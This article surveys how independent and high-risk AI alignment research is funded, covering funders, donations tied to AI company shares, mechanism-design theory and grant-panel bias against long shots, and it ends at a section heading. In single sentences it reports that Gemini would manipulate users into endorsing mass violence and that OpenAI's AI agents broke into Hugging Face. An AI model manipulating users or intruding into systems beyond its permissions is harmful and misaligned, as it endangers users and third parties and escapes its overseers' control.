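# Funding mechanisms for independent and high-risk AI alignment research

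## Who pays for alignment research, and what makes independent work hard to fund

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ alignment teams. Other researchers work in universities, government testing institutes and small nonprofits, or on their own, and many of them depend on grants from a few very rich donors.

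Much of what alignment researchers produce is a public good, meaning that its benefits reach people whether or not they paid for it. If someone works out how to tell when a chatbot is misleading its user, every developer can apply the method and everyone who talks to chatbots gains. The discoverer has little to sell, so donors have to pay for the work. Each donor has some reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding.

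The projects vary widely. Neuronpedia is a public website for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where researchers can see which of a language model's internal features respond to which text. It began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund, a nonprofit platform where donors choose among posted projects, and Manifund reports that DeepMind and Anthropic now use the site. FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, tests how finished models behave. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused when a tester openly asked it to. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), which announces a $500,000 grant for the laboratory's next tests. Other work is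 more theoretical. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund pays for small projects on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off.

"Independent" alignment research can mean three things. A researcher may have no employer and live on a grant or savings. A researcher or small team may have no university or established institute to hold the money and sign the contracts. Or the work may involve no money from an AI company, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a finding about that company's models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with employees and a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, is independent only in this last sense. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.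 By contrast, a person working alone at home may run every experiment on an AI company's computing credits. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Here, an independent researcher is someone doing alignment research outside an AI company, and often outside a university or established institute.

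A high-risk project will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker, explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it will back work with a high chance of failure "if the value upon success could be very large", such as a niche policy proposal that governments will most likely ignore but might adopt. High-risk projects are different from harmful ones, which could leave the world worse off, for instance by speeding up dangerous capabilities, and may be quite likely to work. The Thinking Machines announcement gives the example of skills that let a model find and patch security flaws but can also help attackers exploit unpatched systems.

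Failed bets are harder to tell apart from harmful ones than these definitions suggest. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives are "biased against research ambition" and thanked people whose ambitious safety projects had come to nothing, unless the work was likely to do active harm. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people who went into it could have done instead. On that view, a long run of failures uses up scarce researchers as well as grant money.

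### The funders in late 2026

The figures below are from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of grantmakers in AI safety. The field includes policy, security and training as well as alignment research. The figures are as of 1 November, and many are estimates.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409M | $1B | Specific calls only |
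| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | Not given | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
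| Lightcone Commons | Platform for several donors, launched in 2026 | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation, now also a grantmaker | About $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | Not given | About $10M | Yes |
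| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total of some $566 million, and it accounts for 54 percent of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both shares are rough because the totals count some money twice when one funder gives through another, and because the $1 billion expected from Coefficient in 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general. Funding looks even more concentrated when counted by donor rather than by fund, because Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons.

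The six funders that take general applications expect to distribute about $142 million together in 2026, or one dollar in thirteen. The others find most of their grantees themselves. Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety. Coefficient runs open calls for training programmes and events, but its broad call for technical work has closed. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, published under Coefficient's former name, Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million over five months for anything from credits for running experiments to founding new organisations.

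### Money from AI company shares

Donors expect far larger sums soon, because shareholders in AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three potential sources of giving. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into its own Public Benefit Fund. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme that adds one or three shares for each share an employee pledges. The seven cofounders have said they will give away 80 percent of their holdings, some $112 billion at the offering price. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI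 list their shares. One percent of that would roughly equal everything Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

Nobody knows how much of any charitable giving from Anthropic's IPO will reach alignment research. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that charities for global poverty and animal welfare were preparing for the same money. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Much of the staff's giving may also stay for years in donor-advised funds, where a donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no deadline for paying out.

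These sums also depend on Anthropic's share price. One estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders', fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within four days of the listing. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who runs Manifund, asks how badly a crash would hurt the field and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. A commenter put the chance of an 80 percent fall in the leading companies' value within two years at 10 percent or more. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on how highly investors value them. Some funders try to limit their ties to these companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient by default gives any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

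### Is money still the shortage?

Some grantmakers now think that good projects, and people able to recognise them, are scarcer than money. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation's spending had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", and that when the team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready to start. In September 2026 the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, sought founders through *Project Tailwind*, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million for new organisations to take on problems "that no one owns".

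Differences in grant size explain part of the shortage of judgement. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and Manifund's was about $41,000. A small proposal can take as long to assess as a large one, so a grantmaker who handles only large ones can give away about forty times as much money in the same time. Coefficient has about 75 people working on AI safety, including support staff. To spend a billion dollars, they would have to average more than $13 million each, which would leave few of them a day to assess a $20,000 request from a stranger.

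Small and unconnected applicants have a harder time getting funded. In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new programme within Manifund, gave out $1 million and funded 33 of 581 applications. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 that a competent reviewer thought worth funding got nothing from that round. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round funded eight of more than 100 applicants.

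Connections also matter a lot. *What's wrong with grantmaking* reproduces a set of questions for judging applicants, including "How strongly do people they've worked with endorse them?" A capable newcomer who has worked with nobody in the field has no good answer to that question. Garg wrote *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* from this position, after months of mostly unsuccessful applications for research posts in AI safety.

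The two accounts are compatible. Favaloro's team was looking for projects that were already excellent and ready, so it would have passed over an unknown person with a half-formed plan. Very small grants have also become much easier to get. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, and it decides on requests of up to $20,000 in five days on average. Most of those grants are only around $3,000, though, and a year's salary is harder to get for someone the large funders have never heard of.

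### What an individual runs into

Many donors can give only to registered charities, or lose a tax deduction if they give to anyone else. Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, which excludes individual researchers. The usual remedy is fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives the money on the researcher's behalf, checks that the purpose is charitable, and passes it on. Manifund does this for grants made through its platform, and also handles the grant agreement and bank transfer. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, individuals whose work qualifies will get sponsorship, but sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. Sponsorship also takes work for the sponsor. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund cited friction over grants to individuals as part of the reason they closed it in August 2026.

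Some funders accept only applicants who have an office, as universities do, to sign contracts, run the payroll and answer the funder's auditors. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training AI, pays awards from its $5 million safety fund to the researcher's institution, and all five Founders Pledge grants in early 2026 went to organisations.

The timing of grants also makes independent work hard to fund. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* puts the average wait for a decision on a charitable grant at six months or more, though Lightcone's managers are selling a faster service and several of the small funders already answer within weeks. Even a shorter wait is awkward for someone whose grant lasts six months to a year, because they have to write the next application before the current work has produced anything. A project that was always likely to fail makes this worse.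 After a year the honest report may be that the idea did not work, and a funder who has never met the researcher cannot easily tell a good attempt from an idle one.

Funding mechanisms for this work differ in who judges it and when. In a traditional grant, a funder pays in advance, after a panel or program officer has judged a proposal. In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to grant as they see fit. In the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons use, evaluators state how much they value each further dollar to each project, and software turns their answers into allocations. In an assurance contract, the organiser collects pledges only if they reach a set total. A dominant assurance contract adds a refund bonus, an extra payment to pledgers if the total falls short. Quadratic funding matches donations from a central pool,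 and many small donors attract more matching money than a few large ones. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on the credit for a project. Early backers buy it hoping to sell it later to a retroactive funder, a donor who pays for results after they can be seen.

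## What the theory of incentives says about paying for risky research

Funders face the same few problems whichever of these mechanisms they use. Donors wait for one another to give, applicants know more about their projects than the funder does, nobody can watch the applicants work, and experts disagree about what is worth trying. Economists have studied these problems for decades, mostly in public works and company research. Two invented projects help show how the economists' findings apply to alignment research.

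### Two projects

Each project costs $100,000. The steady project might extend an existing test for whether a chatbot is misleading its users. It has an 80 percent chance of producing results worth $150,000, so its expected value is $120,000. The long shot might be an attempt to prove that a certain way of training a model can never make it deceptive. It produces results worth either $6 million or nothing. The value of the results is their benefit to everybody, and the researcher receives only the grant.

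Five experts read the long shot's proposal and put its chance of success at 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1 percent. The average is 5 percent, which makes the project worth $300,000, two and a half times as much as the steady one. The median is 1 percent, which makes it worth $60,000. The project is worth its cost if its true chance of success is above about 1.7 percent, so a funder who goes by the average will pay for it and a funder who goes by the median will turn it down.

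### Why donors wait for one another

Suppose four donors want the steady project done, and its expected results are worth $60,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 to them. Together they value it at $120,000, more than the $100,000 it costs, but none of them would pay for it alone. They could split the bill in proportion to how much each values the work, but then each could save money by understating that value. The economist Paul Samuelson gave this problem its modern form in 1954. With a public good, he wrote, it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much they want it. Alex Tabarrok, who invented refund bonuses, quotes the line in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* and presents them as a challenge to Samuelson's pessimism.

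*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) shows how far voluntary giving falls short when donors can give any amount. Funding is at the best level when one more dollar would bring exactly one dollar of total benefit to everyone. Donors who consider only their own benefit stop much earlier. If ten donors benefit equally, they stop when another dollar would still bring ten dollars of total benefit. If they benefit unequally, the total depends only on the donor who benefits most, and the others have no reason to add anything.

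Philanthropists are somewhat different. A donor who cares about everybody equally counts the whole $120,000 and would pay for the steady project alone. But that donor would still prefer somebody else to pay, because the $100,000 could then go to another project. When two foundations think this way about the same application, each gains by waiting for the other to pay, which delays the researcher's funding.

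### Why no rule solves the whole problem

Economists have looked for a funding rule that is truthful, efficient and budget-balanced. Under a truthful rule, each donor does best by stating what a project is really worth to them, whatever the others state. An efficient rule funds a project exactly when its total value to the donors exceeds its cost. Under a budget-balanced rule, the donors' payments add up to the cost. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no rule can have all three properties.

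The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the best-known truthful and efficient rule, illustrates the difficulty. Each of the four donors agrees to pay $25,000 if the steady project goes ahead, then states how much the project is worth to them. Anyone whose statement changes the decision pays an extra charge equal to the net loss that the change causes the others. Without the largest donor, the other three would reject the project, because it is worth $60,000 to them and their shares come to $75,000. The largest donor changes the decision, so they pay an extra $15,000. They would not gain by lying, because the size of the charge depends only on what the others state, and $40,000 in total is still a good price for something worth $60,000 to them.

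The group has now paid $115,000 for a $100,000 project. Refunding the extra $15,000 to the other three donors would give them a reason to lie. The smallest donor could claim to value the project at nothing. The project would still go ahead, the largest donor's charge would rise to $25,000, and the smallest donor's share of the refund would rise from $5,000 to $8,333. To keep everyone honest, the surplus has to leave the group. *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that every truthful and efficient rule belongs to the same family, so a cleverer design would not avoid this.

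Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, proved that if a group wants honest valuations and a balanced budget, and does not decide by lottery, it has to ignore at least one member's valuation and give that member whatever the others pay in charges. If our four donors ignored the largest, they would reject a project that is worth $120,000 to them. The worst possible loss per member shrinks as the group grows, but that helps little in a field where one foundation supplies about half the money. Nath and Sandholm also describe rules that are efficient, balance the budget, and make honesty each member's best policy on average, though not in every case. These rules require all members to know how likely each valuation is, but funders of new research rarely know that much about each other.

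Donors to charity can walk away, so a funding rule must also leave each of them at least as well off as before. In the example, two donors pay $25,000 each for something worth $20,000 and $10,000 to them, so both would do better to stay out. No truthful and efficient rule can meet this condition for every participant without outside money. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, calculated how much an organiser would need to know beforehand to escape this result. With ten participants, the organiser would have to know the size of any possible gain to within a tenth. For a project like the steady one, that could mean knowing that the gain, if there is one, lies between $18,000 and $20,000, and hardly anyone could know that about a research proposal.

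Every mechanism for funding alignment research therefore gives something up:

- A foundation that makes traditional grants spends its own money, so no donor has to reveal anything. It gives up the guarantee of efficiency, because its staff can only guess what the work is worth to everyone else. Regranting rests on one person's guess.
- The S-process relies on evaluators to state their valuations honestly.
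- In an assurance contract, donors can still pledge less than the project is worth to them. If there is a refund bonus, the organiser needs money to pay it when a campaign fails.
- Quadratic funding gives up the balanced budget. Buterin and colleagues assume that taxes cover the gap between what donors give and what projects receive, and in practice a sponsor fills the matching pool.
- With impact certificates, a retroactive funder's valuation stands in for everybody's.

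### What the funder cannot see

Even a single donor with plenty of money has to decide which applicants to believe. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) separates two problems. Hidden information is what the applicant knows about the project and the funder does not. Hidden action, or hidden effort, is what the researcher does with the money after receiving it.

In 1609, Galileo offered the Doge of Venice "a new invention of a telescope". He had only improved the telescope. He also hinted that the Doge could control its spread, when rich Venetians were already buying telescopes as toys. Galileo got a raise and tenure, discovered four moons of Jupiter within months, and used the discovery to get a better post in Tuscany. He was an excellent person to fund even though his pitch was misleading.

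Shirking is much harder to detect in the long shot than in the steady project. Suppose a funder suspects that one grantee in ten will do no real work. An honest attempt at the steady project fails only 20 percent of the time, so a failure should raise the funder's suspicion from 10 percent to 36 percent. An honest attempt at the long shot fails 95 percent of the time, even on the experts' average estimate, so a failure should raise it only to 10.5 percent.

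Carnehl and colleagues give several reasons to pay researchers in advance, even though paying only for results would remove the temptation to idle. Many researchers cannot start without money. Scientists will also accept lower salaries in return for the freedom to choose their own questions, which suggests that many of them would work hard without supervision. And success is often impossible to define beforehand. The Wolfskehl Prize was offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles won it in 1997. Mathematicians could agree on what counted as a proof, but there is no such test for whether a project has explained why models deceive people.

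### Paying someone to explore

A researcher who works hard may still choose something safe. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled how to pay someone to try a new approach. The researcher works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period, they can idle, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is uncertain. The new method looks worse than the familiar one at first, but better if it succeeds once.

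For example, suppose a researcher has two periods and can try one method in each. A familiar method works 80 percent of the time. A new method has a 70 percent chance of always working, and otherwise never works. Using the familiar method twice gives 1.6 successes on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, gives 1.64. The new method is worth trying first, even though it is more likely to fail in that period, because the researcher can use the result to choose a method for the second.

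The funder in the model sees only successes and failures, and cannot make the researcher pay money back. Manso derived the cheapest payments that would persuade the researcher to explore. The funder should pay nothing for an early success, because a bonus would push the researcher towards the familiar method. It should reward success in the second period, including after an early failure, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

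Sometimes the funder should even pay for the early failure itself, because failure can be stronger evidence than success that the researcher tried the new method. In the example, an early failure is 1.5 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one (30 percent against 20), while two successes in a row are only 1.09 times as likely (70 percent against 64). If the familiar method is tempting enough, the cheapest contract therefore includes a payment for failing. That payment also makes idling more attractive, so the funder has to offer a larger reward for two successes as well.

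The funder also has to commit to both periods at the start. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for getting people to use familiar methods. To get people to explore, short contracts always cost more than a long one, and they do not work if the new method is hard enough for the researcher. Many independent alignment researchers live on short grants.

In Manso's model, the threat of ending funding after a failure discourages idling but also pushes researchers towards safe methods. Carnehl and colleagues favour paying grants in stages to ensure that researchers use the money well. Whether stages are a good idea depends on whether the funder worries more about idling or about excessive caution. A funder who has never met the applicant may reasonably fear idling and pay in stages. If a researcher has already shown that they work hard, excessive caution is the bigger danger,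 and a longer commitment makes sense.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, using a task in which people could stay with a known approach or search for a better one. People who were rewarded for later success and not penalized for early failure innovated more, and performed better, than people on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. But the experimenters could score every attempt, which funders of alignment research usually cannot do.

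Rewarding success can also backfire when the measure of success is noisy. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that pay engineers for each product change that passes a statistical test. At a common threshold, a change that does nothing passes one time in forty. If the bonus is more than forty times what a test costs the engineer, the engineer gains on average by submitting useless changes. A share of the long-run value would discourage this if the engineer also shared the losses, but there is a limit to what a company can charge an employee. Even so, Liu and colleagues find that a plain bonus is the best of the simple contracts when the typical change has no effect. A funder who paid for every positive finding in alignment would have the same problem with lucky results, and could not ask a researcher to cover the damage if other people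 relied on a wrong one.

Manso's model also leaves out the main attraction of the long shot, which is that a success would be worth 40 times as much as the steady project's result. In the model, a success is worth the same whichever method produced it, so exploring is worthwhile only because the researcher can repeat a discovery. The long shot has one chance to succeed, and there may be no second period in which to reward the researcher, so the funder has to judge the quality of the attempt.

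### When experts disagree

The funder of the long shot can combine the five estimates in several ways, and the answer depends on the choice.

| Method | Chance of success | Expected value | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 5% | $300,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean, which gives extreme estimates less weight | About 2.1% | About $125,000 | Yes |
| Average without the 20 percent estimate | 1.25% | $75,000 | No |
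| Median | 1% | $60,000 | No |

If the funder thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of success is the average of their estimates. Suppose instead that the funder knows only that the true chance is either 20 percent, as the optimist said, or 1 percent. Because the funder stands to lose only $100,000 and to gain $5.9 million, the grant is worth making if there is at least a 3.5 percent chance that the optimist is right.

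Neither the median nor a majority vote reflects how strongly the minority disagrees. Buterin and colleagues criticise one-person-one-vote systems for this, arguing that funding follows the median voter when it ought to follow the mean. As a result, "entrepreneurial public goods", whose value few people understand at the time, may get nothing. *Choose Your Moments*, by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, studied which projects scientists prefer to fund and found that many see disagreement about a project as a reason to be interested in it.

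The average is the better guide when the optimist may know something the others do not, perhaps from working with the applicant or trying a small version of the idea. The three experts who said 1 percent may also all be relying on the same old result, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

But sometimes the optimist is wrong. One of the others may have tried the idea and know why it fails. The funder can often find this out by asking the optimist to answer the objection. Projects that could do harm are also different, because the possible loss is no longer limited to $100,000 and one mistaken enthusiast can cause it. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, matters most for regranting.

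Mistakes also add up when a funder reads many proposals. If 100 proposals like the long shot each have a true chance of 1 percent, and each of five experts has a one in twenty chance of wrongly saying 20 percent, about 23 proposals will get at least one mistaken high estimate. Averaging will approve all of them, and the funder will spend $2.3 million on work with an expected value of about $1.4 million. If one of the 100 proposals has a true chance of 20 percent and an expert recognises it, the expected value rises to about $2.5 million, slightly more than the same $2.3 million cost. The case for averaging therefore depends on how common good long shots are and how often experts recognise them.

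Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the optimist really believed 3 percent, the average would be 1.6 percent and the funder would reject the project, but the optimist could get it funded by saying 20 percent. Exaggerating doesn't work under the median rule, because the middle estimate stays at 1 percent whatever the optimist says, even if the optimist has excellent reasons for a higher estimate.

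Settling these arguments by results takes many grants. Suppose a funder backs twenty long shots for $2 million and all of them fail. This would happen 36 percent of the time if the true chance of success were 5 percent, and 82 percent of the time if it were 1 percent, so the funder has learned fairly little. A hundred failures would make the answer clear, but they would cost $10 million. It is usually cheaper to test the optimist's reasons with a small first grant. Liu and colleagues cite research on companies that supports this approach: when a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, it is better to test many ideas roughly than a few thoroughly.

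### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Of the five experts, only the two who said 20 and 2 percent would approve the long shot, so whether it is funded depends on which expert the funder gives a budget to. Giving the decision to someone close to the work reduces the problem of hidden information, but that person may also be a friend of the applicant.

If a funder pays before the work, the researcher can live on the grant while doing the research, but can also take the money and do little. If the funder pays afterwards, somebody must put up the money first, and the reward must make up for all the attempts that fail. For a $100,000 project, a researcher who believes the chance of success is 5 percent would need a prize of $2 million to break even on average. One who believes it is 1 percent would need $10 million, which is more than the results are worth. The researcher may also have to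 wait a long time for the prize, since Franzoni and Stephan, who study the economics of science, report concerns that the rewards of risky research appear only after a long delay.

When a project funded by a traditional grant fails, the donor loses the money and the researcher may lose a year. People who risk their own money have a reason to judge carefully, but few individuals can afford to lose $100,000 on something that will probably fail. A large foundation can afford to fund twenty such projects even if most of them fail. Investors can also take on the risk, but they do not pay for any harm beyond the money they put in, which is a problem for impact certificates.

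Funding mechanisms differ in how they handle disagreement about whether a project is worth funding. A regrantor can fund a project that nobody else supports. In an assurance contract, the pledges can come from a few large donors or many small ones. Under quadratic funding, a project with a single strong believer receives almost no matching money, however good that person's reasons are.

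## How grant panels choose, and why they tend to avoid long shots

Most of what researchers know about how panels judge traditional grants comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. In 2016 the NIH gave out more than 80 percent of its $30 billion budget through these panels. Alignment funders are much smaller, and many use shorter forms and fewer reviewers, but their applicants go through most of the same steps.

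### From call to payline

The funder issues a call describing the work it wants, though the NIH also accepts proposals that don't answer a call. The applicant then writes a proposal, which can be up to 12 pages for the NIH's main grant, the R01. NIH staff send it to a panel of about twenty scientists, and two to five of them read it closely and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). As Carson and colleagues explain, reviewers consider the project's significance and innovation to judge how much it matters, and its approach, researcher and research environment to judge whether it will work.

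The staff average these first scores and drop the worse half of the applications without discussion. The panel then meets and discusses each of the rest for about 15 minutes. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine. The assigned reviewers announce and explain their scores, the other members ask questions, and the assigned reviewers announce their final scores. Everybody else scores in private, but members who want to score outside the assigned reviewers' range have to tell the room. The final score is the average for the whole panel.

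The NIH converts that average into a percentile rank among applications judged by the same panel, then funds projects in that order until the money runs out. The worst rank funded is called the payline. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) note in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* that the payline seldom goes beyond the 20th percentile and has been close to the 10th at some institutes. Officials depart from the order about one time in twenty. Grant recipients report on their work and can then apply for a renewal, which goes through review again.

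### Where the long shot drops out

Suppose the steady project and the long shot both go to such a panel, and three of the five experts read each proposal. All three give the steady project a 3, because it will probably work and the results will be useful. The optimist, who put the long shot's chance of success at 20 percent, would give it a 1. The expert who said 2 percent would give it a 5, and those who said 1 percent would give it a 6.

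The long shot averages 4.0 or 4.3 if the optimist is one of its three readers. There is a 40 percent chance that the optimist is not, in which case it averages 5.7 or 6. Pier and colleagues ran four experimental panels under the NIH's rules, and no application with a first average worse than 3.3 reached discussion. By that standard, the long shot drops out before the meeting whichever three people read it, so the optimist never gets to explain what the others have missed.

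The scoring scale also works against the long shot. The optimist thinks the long shot is worth $1.2 million, ten times as much as the steady project, but can score it only two points better, while a reviewer who thinks it is nearly worthless can score it six points worse.

A funder could give extra credit to projects that divide reviewers, and many scientists would like that. Carson and colleagues asked 313 NIH-funded researchers to rank real project abstracts with randomly assigned scores. The researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If a third of a large panel gave the long shot a 1 and the rest gave it a 6, the variance would be about 5.6. Credit for that variance would improve the long shot's score by roughly 0.6 points, from 4.3 to about 3.8, still well behind the steady project. In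 a second experiment, with 250 other researchers, those who had to cut a project from their list tended to drop one that reviewers disagreed about.

### Do reviewers mark down new and risky ideas?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how novelty affects reviewers' scores in a real competition for research on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They assigned 150 proposals at random to 142 researchers, who each scored 15 from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. To measure novelty, they counted how many pairs of the subject keywords a librarian had given each proposal had never appeared together in the medical literature. Other things being equal, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points below the least novel, or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of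 proposals accounted for the drop. At lower levels of novelty, a small increase raised the score.

The 2.7-point gap depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The experimenters could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for each proposal's topic and format and for the applicant's publication record. They could do this for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. Without adjustment, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

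Their other main result is firmer because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, with a gap of about one point between the nearest and most distant reviewers. The explanation that best fits the data is that specialists notice more flaws. A funder who sends a long shot to specialists should therefore expect lower scores than generalists would give, whatever the proposal's merits.

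In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied risk separately from novelty. They looked at 103,164 rounds of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45 percent. They used four measures of risk-taking and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Sign of risk | What it measures | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
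|---|---|---|
| Uneven results | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Change of direction | Share of topic combinations new to the researcher | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing apart | Share of topic combinations that no other grantee in the area used | 4.0 points lower |

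Novel work was more likely to win renewal. This seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, but an idea can be new without being likely to fail. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, few doctors believed them, but the idea was simple to test. This evidence suggests that panels avoid long shots mainly because the projects will probably fail, rather than because they are new.

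These are correlations, and they cover only researchers who had already won one grant. Some of the signs of risk may also reflect weak work. A grant that produced one famous paper and one that nobody read counts as risky by the first measure, but the panel may have disliked the second paper. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think the penalty is too high. It was generally larger for first-time grantees and in newer areas of research, where panels know least about a project's potential value and would learn the most from funding it. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones also led to more citations in patents, as one would expect if panels had held risky projects to a higher standard. Many independent alignment researchers are first-time applicants in a new area, so they have both disadvantages.

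This caution has several causes. Applicants who expect it propose safer work. In a survey of recipients of Fast Grants, a quick-response science fund, 78 percent said they would change their research substantially if grant agencies did not constrain them. Reviewers weigh feasibility heavily, and criticism from colleagues lowers their scores more than praise raises them. Officials at public agencies have to show politicians a steady run of successes.

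### Different panels, different verdicts

Pier and colleagues gave the same pool of 25 real cancer grant proposals to four panels, with 42 experienced reviewers in all. On the final scale, from 10 (best) to 90, one proposal got 20 from the first panel, 29 from the second and 50 from the third. The fourth panel dropped it without discussion.

Discussion made the members of each panel agree more with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 after it, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to slightly below zero. Videotapes of the meetings suggest that this happened because each panel settled on its own idea of what a score such as 4 meant. In one panel, three reviewers had each announced a final score of 4, and all three changed to a 5 after the chair remarked that the concerns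 they had raised were serious.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded that the outcome of a review depended more on the reviewer than on the research. The study used mock panels, and all 25 proposals had won NIH funding, either at once or after revision. Reviewers therefore had to choose among good proposals, which makes agreement harder, but real funders have the same difficulty near the funding cutoff.

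Agreement among reviewers varies between funders. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* gives averages of 0.18 to 0.37 for programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a European Union fellowship scheme, where groups of three experts judged each proposal. It is unclear whether funders can increase agreement by picking different reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found mostly small links between disagreement and factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

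### How well scores predict results

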